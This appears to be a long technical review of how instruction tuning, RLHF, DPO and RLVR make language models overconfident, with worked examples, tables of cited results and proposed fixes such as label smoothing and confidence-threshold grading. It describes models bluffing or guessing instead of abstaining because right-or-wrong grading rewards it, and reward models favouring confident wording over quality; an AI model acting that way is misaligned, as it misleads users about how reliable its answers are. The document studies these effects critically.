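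Suppose a model has a 20% chance of beginning its answer with an option letter and, if it does, a 70% chance of choosing B. The probability of B is then only 14%, so the model looks underconfident. Five solved examples in the prompt can raise the chance of beginning with a letter to nearly 100% without changing the 70%, so the probability of B rises to about 70%. He et al. found that base models behave roughly like this. Examples made them answer with letters, and their confidence was then well calibrated.

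Ideally, instruction tuning would do the same. But the loss on a tuning example is the sum of two parts:

loss = −log P(answer | question, format) − log P(format | question)

Each example shows one format and one answer, so training pushes the probabilities of both towards 1. The model has to become more certain about the format, but training also makes it more certain about the answer.

To test this, the team tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to judge whether two Quora questions were duplicates. The model had to reply "(A)" or "(B)". The team trained one version with the loss computed only on the opening bracket, which represents the format, a second with the loss only on the letter, and a third with the loss on both. They then tested all three on MMLU.

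The model trained only on the bracket did about as well without examples as the base model did with five, and its ECE and confidence were also close to the base model's. The other two models were overconfident on MMLU, although the Quora task is unrelated to exam questions. A model can therefore gain zero-shot performance on lettered questions without losing calibration.

But producing the bracket is a very small part of following instructions. He et al. call the experiment a proof of concept because it is unclear how to separate the format from the answer in open-ended replies. Even in this experiment the separation was imperfect, since training on the bracket also affected the letter probabilities, and training on the letter affected the bracket.

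Once tuning has changed the answer probabilities, examples in the prompt don't reliably restore them. The team compared the public chat versions of LLaMA and Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with their base models. Examples changed how the chat models formatted their answers but had little effect on their calibration. When the questions were formatted as a conversation, examples improved calibration, but the models were still overconfident.

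### Targets of 100%

Pretraining and ordinary instruction tuning both set a target of 100% for the token in the data and 0% for every other token, so these targets can't cause overconfidence on their own. In the huge collection of text used for pretraining, similar passages continue in different ways, and the model can lower its loss only by spreading its probability among those continuations. A tuning set often gives just one response to each request, so the data does less to keep the model from assigning nearly 100% to the tokens in that response.

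Label smoothing softens the targets. If yₖ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, K is the number of options and β is the amount of smoothing, the new target for option k is

(1 − β) × yₖ + β/K,

and the loss becomes

loss = −Σₖ [(1 − β) × yₖ + β/K] × log pₖ.

With four options and β = 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the correct option and 2.5% for each of the others. The table shows how smoothing changes the loss.

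| Correct option | Each wrong option | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 92.5% | 2.5% | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.001 | 0.60 |

The ordinary loss keeps falling as the model approaches certainty. The smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives the correct option a probability of 92.5%, and it is higher near certainty than at 70%. When a language model trains on text, the options are all the tokens in its vocabulary. With Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the correct token has a target of about 90%, and the others share the remaining 10%.

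The smoothed loss is no longer proper. If one of four options has a 70% chance of being right, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives that option a probability of 0.9 × 70% + 2.5% = 65.5%. Smoothing would therefore make a calibrated model slightly underconfident, and it helps only if something else makes the model overconfident.

Smoothing helped in all of the 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues. The next table gives the ECE on MMLU after tuning without smoothing and with β = 0.1.

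| Tuning data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134, 0.094 | 0.113, 0.073 | 0.343, 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096, 0.028 | 0.050, 0.012 | 0.341, 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071, 0.014 | 0.038, 0.016 | 0.353, 0.016 |

ECE also fell in all the comparisons on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, and accuracy never changed by more than about one percentage point. (For HellaSwag, the figures for Mistral and Gemma after Alpaca are identical, so one set is probably a copying error.)

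A 2026 multilingual study by Huang and colleagues found a change in the same direction. They smoothed only the tuning data, which were in widely used languages, yet calibration improved across the languages tested. On the 42-language test, the ECE of Gemma tuned on OpenHermes fell from 0.32 to 0.04, slightly below its base version's. The gains were smaller on the harder 29-language test, where the ECE of Llama tuned on the same data fell from 0.159 to 0.153.

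Smoothing also helped less in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 than in the 8-billion-parameter version. The 2025 paper offers a mathematical explanation. A model computes its token scores from an internal vector, whose length limits how far apart the scores can be. A small model with a large vocabulary therefore can't concentrate its probability as sharply, so smoothing has less overconfidence to correct.

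Gemma 2 2B does not fit this account. It has a very large vocabulary and a short vector, but it was the most overconfident model in the table. The paper attributes this to a cap on Gemma's scores, which it says makes extreme confidence easier, but by the paper's own formula a cap should make it harder.

These experiments show that changing the targets changes calibration, but not that hard targets caused the overconfidence, since smoothing would lower confidence whatever had raised it. In a more specific test, Wang and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B and smoothed the targets only for examples on which the loss was already low, which they treated as known. Across five question sets, average ECE fell from 14.5 to 4.5 points, and average accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.4%.

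When Wang and colleagues instead smoothed every example, or the same number chosen at random, accuracy on the tasks declined. This supports the idea that examples the model already knows cause much of the harm, and that it still needs the full targets to learn new material. In the 2025 study, by contrast, smoothing every example barely affected accuracy, possibly because that study trained models on general instructions and tested them on exam questions, while Wang and colleagues trained models for the tasks they tested.

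### Confidence in the model's own answers

The chat format can add to overconfidence after an answer has been given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six chat models an MMLU question with one of its four options as the answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. They then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They repeated this for every option, so most of the answers attributed to the model were wrong and not its own choice.

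The table shows how much higher average confidence and ECE were when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| Confidence measure | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 0.10 |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Stated phrase | 27 points | 0.26 |

The size of the effect varied greatly. With stated phrases, confidence rose by 46 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 but by only 2.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Average confidence also rose by about 8 to 20 points on school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 8 to 22 points on the original MMLU questions, depending on the measure.

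Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users, would have the opposite effect, making models more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as evidence for that answer, because it would otherwise have given a different one. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment tests only the effect of the framing. Part of that effect may also come from a small difference in wording, because when the prompts requested a percentage, one used the phrase "your answer" and the other "the answer".

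Their remedy is to let the model answer normally, then ask for its confidence in a new user message that includes the answer. This needs no retraining and removes the increases in the table. If the errors reported earlier for chat models came from the same prompts, the average ECE would fall from 0.29 to about 0.19 for P(True), from 0.61 to 0.43 for stated percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for stated phrases. Only the error for stated phrases would then be lower than the base models'.

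Some of that improvement comes from the test itself, since lowering confidence in every answer reduces the error when most answers are wrong. The models also remained inconsistent. Their confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, even when the answers came from the user. For the model's own answers, the totals ranged from 198% to 315%.

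The experiment can't explain why the probabilities of answer letters become too extreme, since the model assigns those probabilities before any answer appears. It also used finished chat models, so it can't show whether supervised tuning in particular causes the bias.

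## How reinforcement learning makes models overconfident

Reinforcement learning replaces the proper loss of supervised tuning with a reward for responses that are correct or that people prefer, and a calibrated model usually doesn't get the highest reward.

### Why a reward for being right does not reward calibration

Take a group of questions that a model can't tell apart, where option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%. The model says A with probability a and B otherwise. It earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its expected reward is

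0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a.

A model that samples in proportion to the odds (a = 0.6) scores 0.52, and a model that always says A scores 0.60. The reward keeps rising as a increases, so training drives the probability of A towards 1. Cross-entropy loss would prevent this, because on the same questions it is lowest at a = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and it reaches 1.85 at a = 0.99.

If answer A is right 60% of the time, it makes sense for a model that has to give one answer to always say A. But its token probability for A is then close to 100%, even though A is wrong 40% of the time. Tests that count only right answers create the same incentive. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that rewarding only right answers also encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain, because a guess sometimes earns 1 and "I don't know" never does.

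Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, unless training also rewards variety, every optimal policy gives a single correct response a probability of 1. Their proof shows only that such a policy is one of the optimal ones, since a model that split its probability among ten correct responses would earn the same reward. But any probability on wrong answers lowers the reward, so the total probability of the correct answer still goes to 1 on the training questions.

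*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward depends only on correctness. "A, 60% sure" and "A, 99% sure" therefore earn the same reward. This reward pushes token probabilities towards certainty but does not directly train the confidence figure that the model states.

### Sharpening as a lower temperature

RLHF usually limits the sharpening with its penalty for moving away from a reference model. The best policy under that penalty has a standard formula, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use to analyse the method:

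π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the starting probability of response y, r(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If the model starts at 60% for A, the best policy gives A a probability of 65% when β is 1, 92% when β is 0.1, and almost exactly 100% when β is 0.01. Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β, though the effect also depends on the scale of the reward.

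Now suppose that the reward rises with the log of the starting probability, so that r(y) = c × log π₀(y) for some positive c. The exponential becomes a power of π₀(y), and

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + c/β).

Raising probabilities to a power and renormalising them is the same as changing the temperature. An exponent of 2.5 corresponds to a temperature of 1/2.5 = 0.4. This exponent turns a 70/30 split into about 89/11, since 0.7^2.5 = 0.410 and 0.3^2.5 = 0.049. Running the trained model at a temperature of 2.5 restores the 70/30 split.

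This is an idealisation, because developers don't compute rewards from the starting probabilities, but there are reasons to expect a similar effect in practice. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, people who rate responses systematically prefer familiar, typical text, which a pretrained model also finds probable. If the reward is for correctness, a calibrated model's expected reward for an option equals the option's probability rather than its logarithm, so the result is close to a temperature change but not identical. With β at 0.1, the equivalent exponent would be 5.9 for a 60/40 split, 5.7 for 70/30 and 4.6 for 90/10, so no single temperature would exactly undo all three.

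The idealisation helps to explain an experiment by Kadavath and colleagues. They used RLHF to make their base models helpful and harmless, and the resulting models looked badly miscalibrated. Running them at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. A single temperature could not have fixed all three if RLHF had changed how the models ranked the options, or had sharpened the probabilities far more on one test than another. The models had mostly kept the information about which answers were doubtful, in compressed form. Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix.

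The repair is also easier for option letters than for long answers. The formula sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, while an ordinary temperature setting acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and with "No" 40% of the time, always followed by the same continuation. The "No" reply then has a probability of 40%, and each "Yes" reply has 6%. Squaring the probabilities of whole replies and rescaling them to sum to 100% raises "No" to 82%, but doing the same token by token lowers it to 31%. The two operations are identical for a one-letter answer.

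Slocum and colleagues asked a preference-tuned Mistral model for short stories. At a token temperature of 1.4, the stories became more varied, but some broke down into non-words.

### Preference collapse

Training on human preferences can also make a model exaggerate the majority's preference when people disagree. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one response and 20% prefer another. A standard reward model learns a reward difference equal to the log of those odds, log 4 = 1.39. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the starting odds by exp(13.9), or about a million. Slocum and colleagues calculate that a model that started with no preference would then generate the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. With β at 1, it would reproduce the 80/20 split.

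Some of this sharpening may be useful. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. Going with the majority filters out the noise, but it also removes real differences of opinion, because the formula treats both the same way.

The starting model can cause collapse too. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives a formula in which the final odds equal the starting odds times the reward model's odds. If a model starts at 99% for one response and 60% of people prefer the other, the preferred response ends up at 1.5%.

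Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses does the same with options A to D on an exam question, whether or not its choice is right. They tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, three trained with DPO and one that they describe as an RLHF model. The models' ECE was between 0.14 and 0.20 on a mixture of general, medical and science questions, and between 0.09 and 0.13 on ARC-Challenge.

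These results show overconfidence more clearly than they show its cause. Xiao and colleagues chose the four models partly because they were badly calibrated, and left out Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent in their tests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that model poorly calibrated on MMLU, so the procedure evidently matters. Xiao and colleagues also don't report whether the models that collapsed most on pairs of responses were the most overconfident on questions. A single fitted temperature removed only 42% to 60% of the error on the mixed questions, so uniform sharpening can't be the whole explanation for these models.

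Slocum and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the penalty so that training preserved more variety. The resulting models were less overconfident on multiple-choice questions than models trained with ordinary DPO. This supports the mechanism, although the change, like label smoothing, would lower confidence regardless of what had raised it. RLHF may also add little overconfidence to a model that is already overconfident, as Zhu and colleagues found.

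### Reward models that favour confident wording

Preference collapse concerns the probabilities of answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a reason why models overstate their confidence when asked to report it. They first tested two models on Commonsense QA, before and after preference training, and asked each to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after answering. One model was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most often associated with RLHF, and the other with DPO. The scores covered a fairly wide range before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards.

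Leng and colleagues suspected that the reward model caused the overconfidence. They took about 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test in which one response in each pair is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each response. They assigned high scores (7 to 10) and low scores (0 to 3) regardless of the response's quality. The table shows the choices of ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, and of a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO, which can also rank responses.

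| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair: chose the better response | 92% | 75% |
| Two copies of the better response: chose the one with high confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Two copies of the worse response: chose the one with high confidence | 87% | 59% |
| Better response with low confidence, worse one with high: chose the better response | 41% | 64% |

ArmoRM almost always preferred the more confident copy of a response, even when the response was bad. In most pairs, a mismatched confidence score made it choose the worse response. The DPO model's bias was much weaker, so the results don't suggest that preference data has a fixed effect.

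The experiment clearly shows a bias in these reward models, but the link between that bias and the overconfidence of chat models is less certain. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no numerical confidence scores, so the reward models must have learned the bias indirectly, perhaps because raters prefer assured prose to hedging. A reward model might also penalise a score of 2 out of 10 after a good response simply because the combination is odd. Still, a policy trained against such a reward model has an incentive to sound sure that a reward for correctness alone doesn't provide.

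### Training on verifiable answers

RLVR removes the human raters and their preference for confident prose. Its usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of responses, often eight, and a program marks each one 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight responses are right, each right one scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, and training makes the tokens of the right responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. When all eight are right, every score is zero, so the question keeps affecting training only until the samples agree. Many developers also leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

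Ma and colleagues tracked this process in Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model that they trained on mathematics problems with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Average confidence, calculated from the response's token probabilities, rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Fan and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on the same collection of problems, but measured the confidence the model stated. The table gives each result before and after training, averaged over five test sets in the first study and seven in the second.

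| Study and measure | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, token probability | 49%, 60% | 0.31, 0.25 | 0.80, 0.75 |
| Ma and colleagues, stated confidence | 46%, 57% | 0.44, 0.37 | 0.61, 0.53 |
| Fan and colleagues, stated confidence | 44%, 71% | 0.47, 0.20 | 0.64, 0.78 |

Both models were still clearly overconfident after training, but their ECE fell in all three rows. Ma and colleagues still conclude that RLVR makes calibration worse, because positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. In the text, they report these figures for AIME 2024, a set of US competition problems, but their full results list them as the average over all five sets and give 0.431 and 0.505 for AIME 2024. ECE also fell on AIME 2024, from 0.461 to 0.370.

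Positive calibration error can't be larger than ECE under the paper's formula, because it adds up only some of the same terms. Here it is larger, so Ma and colleagues probably averaged over just the answers in the overconfident bins. If so, their results mean that the remaining overconfidence became more severe while better answers lowered the overall error. The fall in AUROC is simpler evidence of damage, because it shows that the model's stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones after training.

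The figures from Fan and colleagues fit the idea that rewarding correctness does not change stated confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 91% both before and after training on mathematics. The model became better calibrated because its accuracy rose closer to its confidence, which barely changed. When they trained on programming problems instead, confidence on programming tests appears, by the same calculation, to have fallen from 87% to 76%, but ECE varied a good deal between training runs.

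Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict. They show that if a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, the change that most improves accuracy also raises confidence, which increases the calibration error. But the proof treats accuracy as fixed when working out the effect on calibration. In practice accuracy rises too, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, as happened in their experiment.

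### Supervised tuning and RLVR on the same decisions

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, mainly at Amazon's AWS AI Labs) directly compares supervised tuning with GRPO. The team used each method to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 examples from either Commonsense QA or a content-moderation dataset. They also tested each model on a related dataset it had not trained on, OpenBookQA for Commonsense QA and XSTest for content moderation. They measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token. The table gives accuracy and ECE for the 8-billion-parameter model.

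| Test | Before | Supervised tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense QA | 81%, 0.17 | 81%, 0.06 | 84%, 0.15 |
| OpenBookQA | 92%, 0.07 | 92%, 0.04 | 94%, 0.05 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 82%, 0.17 | 88%, 0.04 | 89%, 0.11 |
| XSTest | 84%, 0.15 | 87%, 0.07 | 86%, 0.14 |

Supervised tuning improved calibration in all twelve combinations of model and test, including on tests the models had not been tuned for. Calibration gets worse when a base model becomes a chat model, but these Qwen3 models started out extremely overconfident and seem to have already been through post-training. The tuning data also closely resembled the tests. The rescaling argument predicts that training with a proper loss on the right kind of question should correct overconfidence.

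RLVR also lowered ECE in all twelve combinations, but only by about as much as its gain in accuracy would explain. On Commonsense QA, accuracy plus ECE was 97% before training and 99% after, so the model remained almost certain of nearly every answer.

To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues had the untrained models answer each question 64 times. In 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, the answer token had a probability above 0.99, whether the answer was right or wrong. They conclude that reinforcement learning had no calibrated responses to reinforce. This matters for rewards that include calibration, since a reward for correctness alone would not have favoured such responses anyway. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar obstacle with stated confidence. If a model's stated numbers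 are tightly clustered before training, it rarely produces others, so there are few alternatives for the reward to reinforce.

Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite answer. The model switched its answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with almost complete confidence. The answer token evidently reflects the conclusion of the preceding reasoning, much as it did in the base models that Zhang and colleagues prompted to explain before answering.

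The supervised models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so confidence measured at the answer token meant different things for each. Part of the apparent harm from RLVR may come from measuring confidence after the reasoning has settled the answer. An experiment that trained both kinds of model to reason, or neither, would separate the effect of the training method from that of reasoning first.

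### Overconfidence from the algorithm itself

Even a reward based on a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied models trained to forecast uncertain events, with a reward based on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The forecasts became overconfident with standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but were well calibrated when that step was removed.

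A small example shows why. An event has a 70% chance, and a group of forecasts lies close to 70%. If the event happens, raising a forecast by a small amount improves its score by 1/0.7 = 1.43 times that amount. If it doesn't happen, the same change costs 1/0.3 = 3.33 times that amount. The average effect is

0.7 × 1.43 − 0.3 × 3.33 = 0,

so the forecasts stay at 70%. But every forecast in the group faces the same outcome, and the scores differ more widely when the unlikely outcome occurs. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two cases count equally. The forecasts then get an upward push 70% of the time and an equally strong downward push 30% of the time, and they drift towards 100%.

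*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents without the division, adds that the distortion doesn't always produce overconfidence. With other scores or more than two outcomes, it can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability from one outcome to another.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length, and this can improve the confidence they state. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary chat models from the same families. Each model answered a question, assessed its answer and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (Two of the six have identical results throughout, so one set may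 be a copying error.)

Better accuracy does not fully explain the gain in calibration. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, R1-Distill-Qwen was right 73% of the time with an ECE of 0.04, while its ordinary counterpart was right 72% of the time with an ECE of 0.13. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in two of the top confidence levels. On a harder set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary version (57% against 64%) but still had a lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25).

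Yoon and colleagues then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to see which parts mattered. When they removed the passages where it explored alternatives or backtracked, its accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 73%, but its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.16, about the same as with no reasoning at all. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised ECE to 0.11 but improved AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84, because the model then used mostly two levels of confidence and chose between them well. Removing the model's explicit assessment of its confidence made little difference.

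The benefit seems to come more from the reasoning than from the training. Adding three examples of this exploratory style to the prompt cut the ordinary GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.15 to 0.03 without changing its weights. R1-Distill-Qwen learned to reason by imitating another model's output, so its results don't show how reinforcement learning affects calibration.

These findings are compatible with the near-certain answer tokens that Yaldiz and colleagues observed. A model may write out a rival answer, reject it, and then give its final choice a token probability of 99%. The rejected answer is still in the text, so the model's stated confidence can reflect that doubt.

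However, calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues forced models to reason for longer by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning. The reasoning models also seldom stated a confidence below 55%, and on the harder factual questions R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was still 0.20.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, go further and argue that long reasoning can itself cause overconfidence, because a model commits to an early guess and then gathers support for it. Their evidence is thin. They tested one 8-billion-parameter model on 47 trick questions, and its ECE fell from 0.10 with light reasoning to 0.02 with heavy reasoning. They also report that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 points at every reasoning length, which is impossible with an ECE that low.

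## Whether lost calibration buys fewer false statements

A calibrated base model has to state some falsehoods, and post-training usually makes a model less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models trade calibration for fewer falsehoods. They write that post-training reduces hallucination "at the cost of reducing calibration as well", citing OpenAI's plots of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. But they also note in the caption that the plots show calibration on a multiple-choice test, while their theorem concerns generative calibration. Only a loss of generative calibration lowers the theorem's minimum rate of false statements.

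### Guessing, bluffing and abstaining

In the earlier example, 20% of the questions concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. Three hypothetical models know all the other birthdays and differ only in how they respond to questions about the missing ones. In the table, δ is the single-threshold measure of generative miscalibration. The ECE covers only the questions that the model answers, and takes the probability the model assigns to its date as its confidence.

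| Response to an unknown birthday | False answers | δ | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess: any of the 365 dates at random | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Bluff: always "1 January", with certainty | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Abstain: "I don't know" | 0% | 0.20 | 0 |

The guessing model is calibrated in both senses. The bluffing model has lost both kinds of calibration but makes just as many errors, since "1 January" is wrong as often as a random date. The abstaining model avoids every error without becoming overconfident. A model therefore has to depart from the training distribution to avoid the forced errors, but some departures don't reduce errors, and overconfidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding them.

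Training that makes a model overconfident can also reduce its false statements when the model has partial knowledge. In the earlier example of two options that are right 60% and 40% of the time, a model that samples in proportion to those odds is wrong 48% of the time. Reinforcement learning cuts this to 40% by pushing the probability of the more likely answer towards 100%. A user could get the same improvement by always taking the original model's most probable answer, and the original 60% would remain an accurate measure of confidence. Neither method helps with an arbitrary fact that the training data leave out, because no answer is more likely than the rest.

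### Post-training and truthfulness

The best-known example is GPT-4, whose truthfulness on TruthfulQA improved while its calibration got worse. But the misconceptions in TruthfulQA are common in the training text, and the theorem assumes text without errors and concerns facts that appear only once. Kalai and colleagues discuss misconceptions separately, under "garbage in, garbage out". Teaching a model not to repeat misconceptions moves it away from the training distribution, but doesn't help it with facts it has never seen, such as a particular person's birthday.

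Kalai and Vempala mention another result from OpenAI that suggests the same thing. Post-training reduced GPT-4's closed-domain hallucinations, which contradict or add to a document in the prompt, more than its open-domain ones. The larger improvement was therefore in errors for which the theorem sets no minimum rate.

Instruction tuning can also make a model less truthful. LIMA, a small set of carefully written tuning examples, includes a response that cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for a claim about brain cells. The reference is too obscure for most models to have learned. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested whether such examples teach models to supply details they don't know.

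Wu and colleagues split the responses in the tuning data into separate claims and measured how uncertain the untuned model was about each one. At each token, they took the model's likely alternatives and calculated how much of their probability went to those that kept the claim's meaning instead of contradicting it. Another language model then rewrote the responses without the most uncertain quarter of the claims. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B for three passes on either the original or the rewritten responses.

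The tuned models wrote 500 biographies and 500 descriptions of subjects that have no Wikipedia page. An automatic fact-checker measured the share of true claims. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model tuned on LIMA alone and judged which was more informative, ignoring truth. A score of 50 is a tie. The table gives results for the biographies, and each cell lists the result for the original data first and the rewritten data second. LFRQA is a set of long answers, written by people, to questions in fields such as finance and medicine.

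| Model and tuning data | True claims | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, LFRQA | 50%, 71% | 16, 10 |
| Llama, LFRQA and LIMA | 47%, 64% | 26, 13 |
| Qwen, LFRQA | 50%, 54% | 48, 40 |
| Qwen, LFRQA and LIMA | 45%, 50% | 36, 45 |

Removing the unfamiliar claims made the models more truthful in all 32 comparisons, which covered both writing tasks and different amounts of LFRQA. Llama's answers became less informative every time, but Qwen's became more informative in 11 of 16 comparisons, so making a model more truthful doesn't always make it less informative. Adding LIMA to the original data made Llama's biographies more informative but less truthful at every amount of LFRQA.

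These comparisons are all between tuned models, so they show that unfamiliar claims in the tuning data do harm, but not whether a tuned model is less truthful than its base model. Kalai and colleagues report that *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that tuning on new information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. Wu and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that tuning rarely does harm if it stops before five passes, but they themselves found harm after three.

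The choice of tuning data may create a real conflict between calibration and truthfulness. Wang and colleagues found that tuning a model on examples it already knows makes it overconfident, while unfamiliar examples seem to make it state more falsehoods. Removing all the unfamiliar claims might therefore make a model both more truthful and more overconfident. Even then, the choice of examples would cause both changes, and the overconfidence itself would not make the model more truthful. Wang and colleagues measured calibration on questions with known answers, and Wu and colleagues measured the truth of long texts, so neither experiment shows both effects in one model.

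### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Models could avoid the forced errors by abstaining, but they often answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation is that most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability q of being right, then

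expected score for guessing = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, and

expected score for abstaining = 0.

At least one guess must have a probability q above zero of being marked correct, because the grader accepts at least one of a finite number of possible responses. Abstaining is therefore never optimal, however unsure the model is. Guessing a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, compared with zero for abstaining. This holds even if the model has a search engine, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails.

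Kalai and colleagues then checked how ten influential benchmarks score "I don't know". They took eight from two public leaderboards and added SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Nine of the ten give no credit for abstaining. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model the same score for submitting a faulty repair as for admitting that it couldn't find a repair.

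The exception is WildBench, in which a language model gives replies to real users a score out of ten. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations, so even there "I don't know" may score lower than a made-up answer. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long wrong answers, so a bluff's average score can be higher than its chance of being right.

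The survey covers the tests that get most of the attention. One of the two leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection that includes some questions whose correct answer is "unknown". One such question describes two people running from an explosion and asks which one planted the bomb.

### Confidence thresholds and behavioural calibration

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence threshold t in its instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

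q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. At t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. At t = 0.75 the formula gives 3 points, although the paper prints 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two-thirds. Ordinary grading is the case where t is 0.

Suppose a cautious model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. A second model gives the same 60 answers but guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 8 right, for a total of 58 right and 42 wrong.

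| Threshold | Cost of an error | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | −68 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −40 | −320 |

The guessing model outscores the cautious one only under ordinary grading. At a threshold of 0.9, even the cautious model would score better by abstaining on every question, so it should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises. A model is behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. (The paper's definition has the model abstain when its chance is greater than the threshold, evidently by mistake.) An examiner can test this by comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage or comparing different wordings of the same answer.

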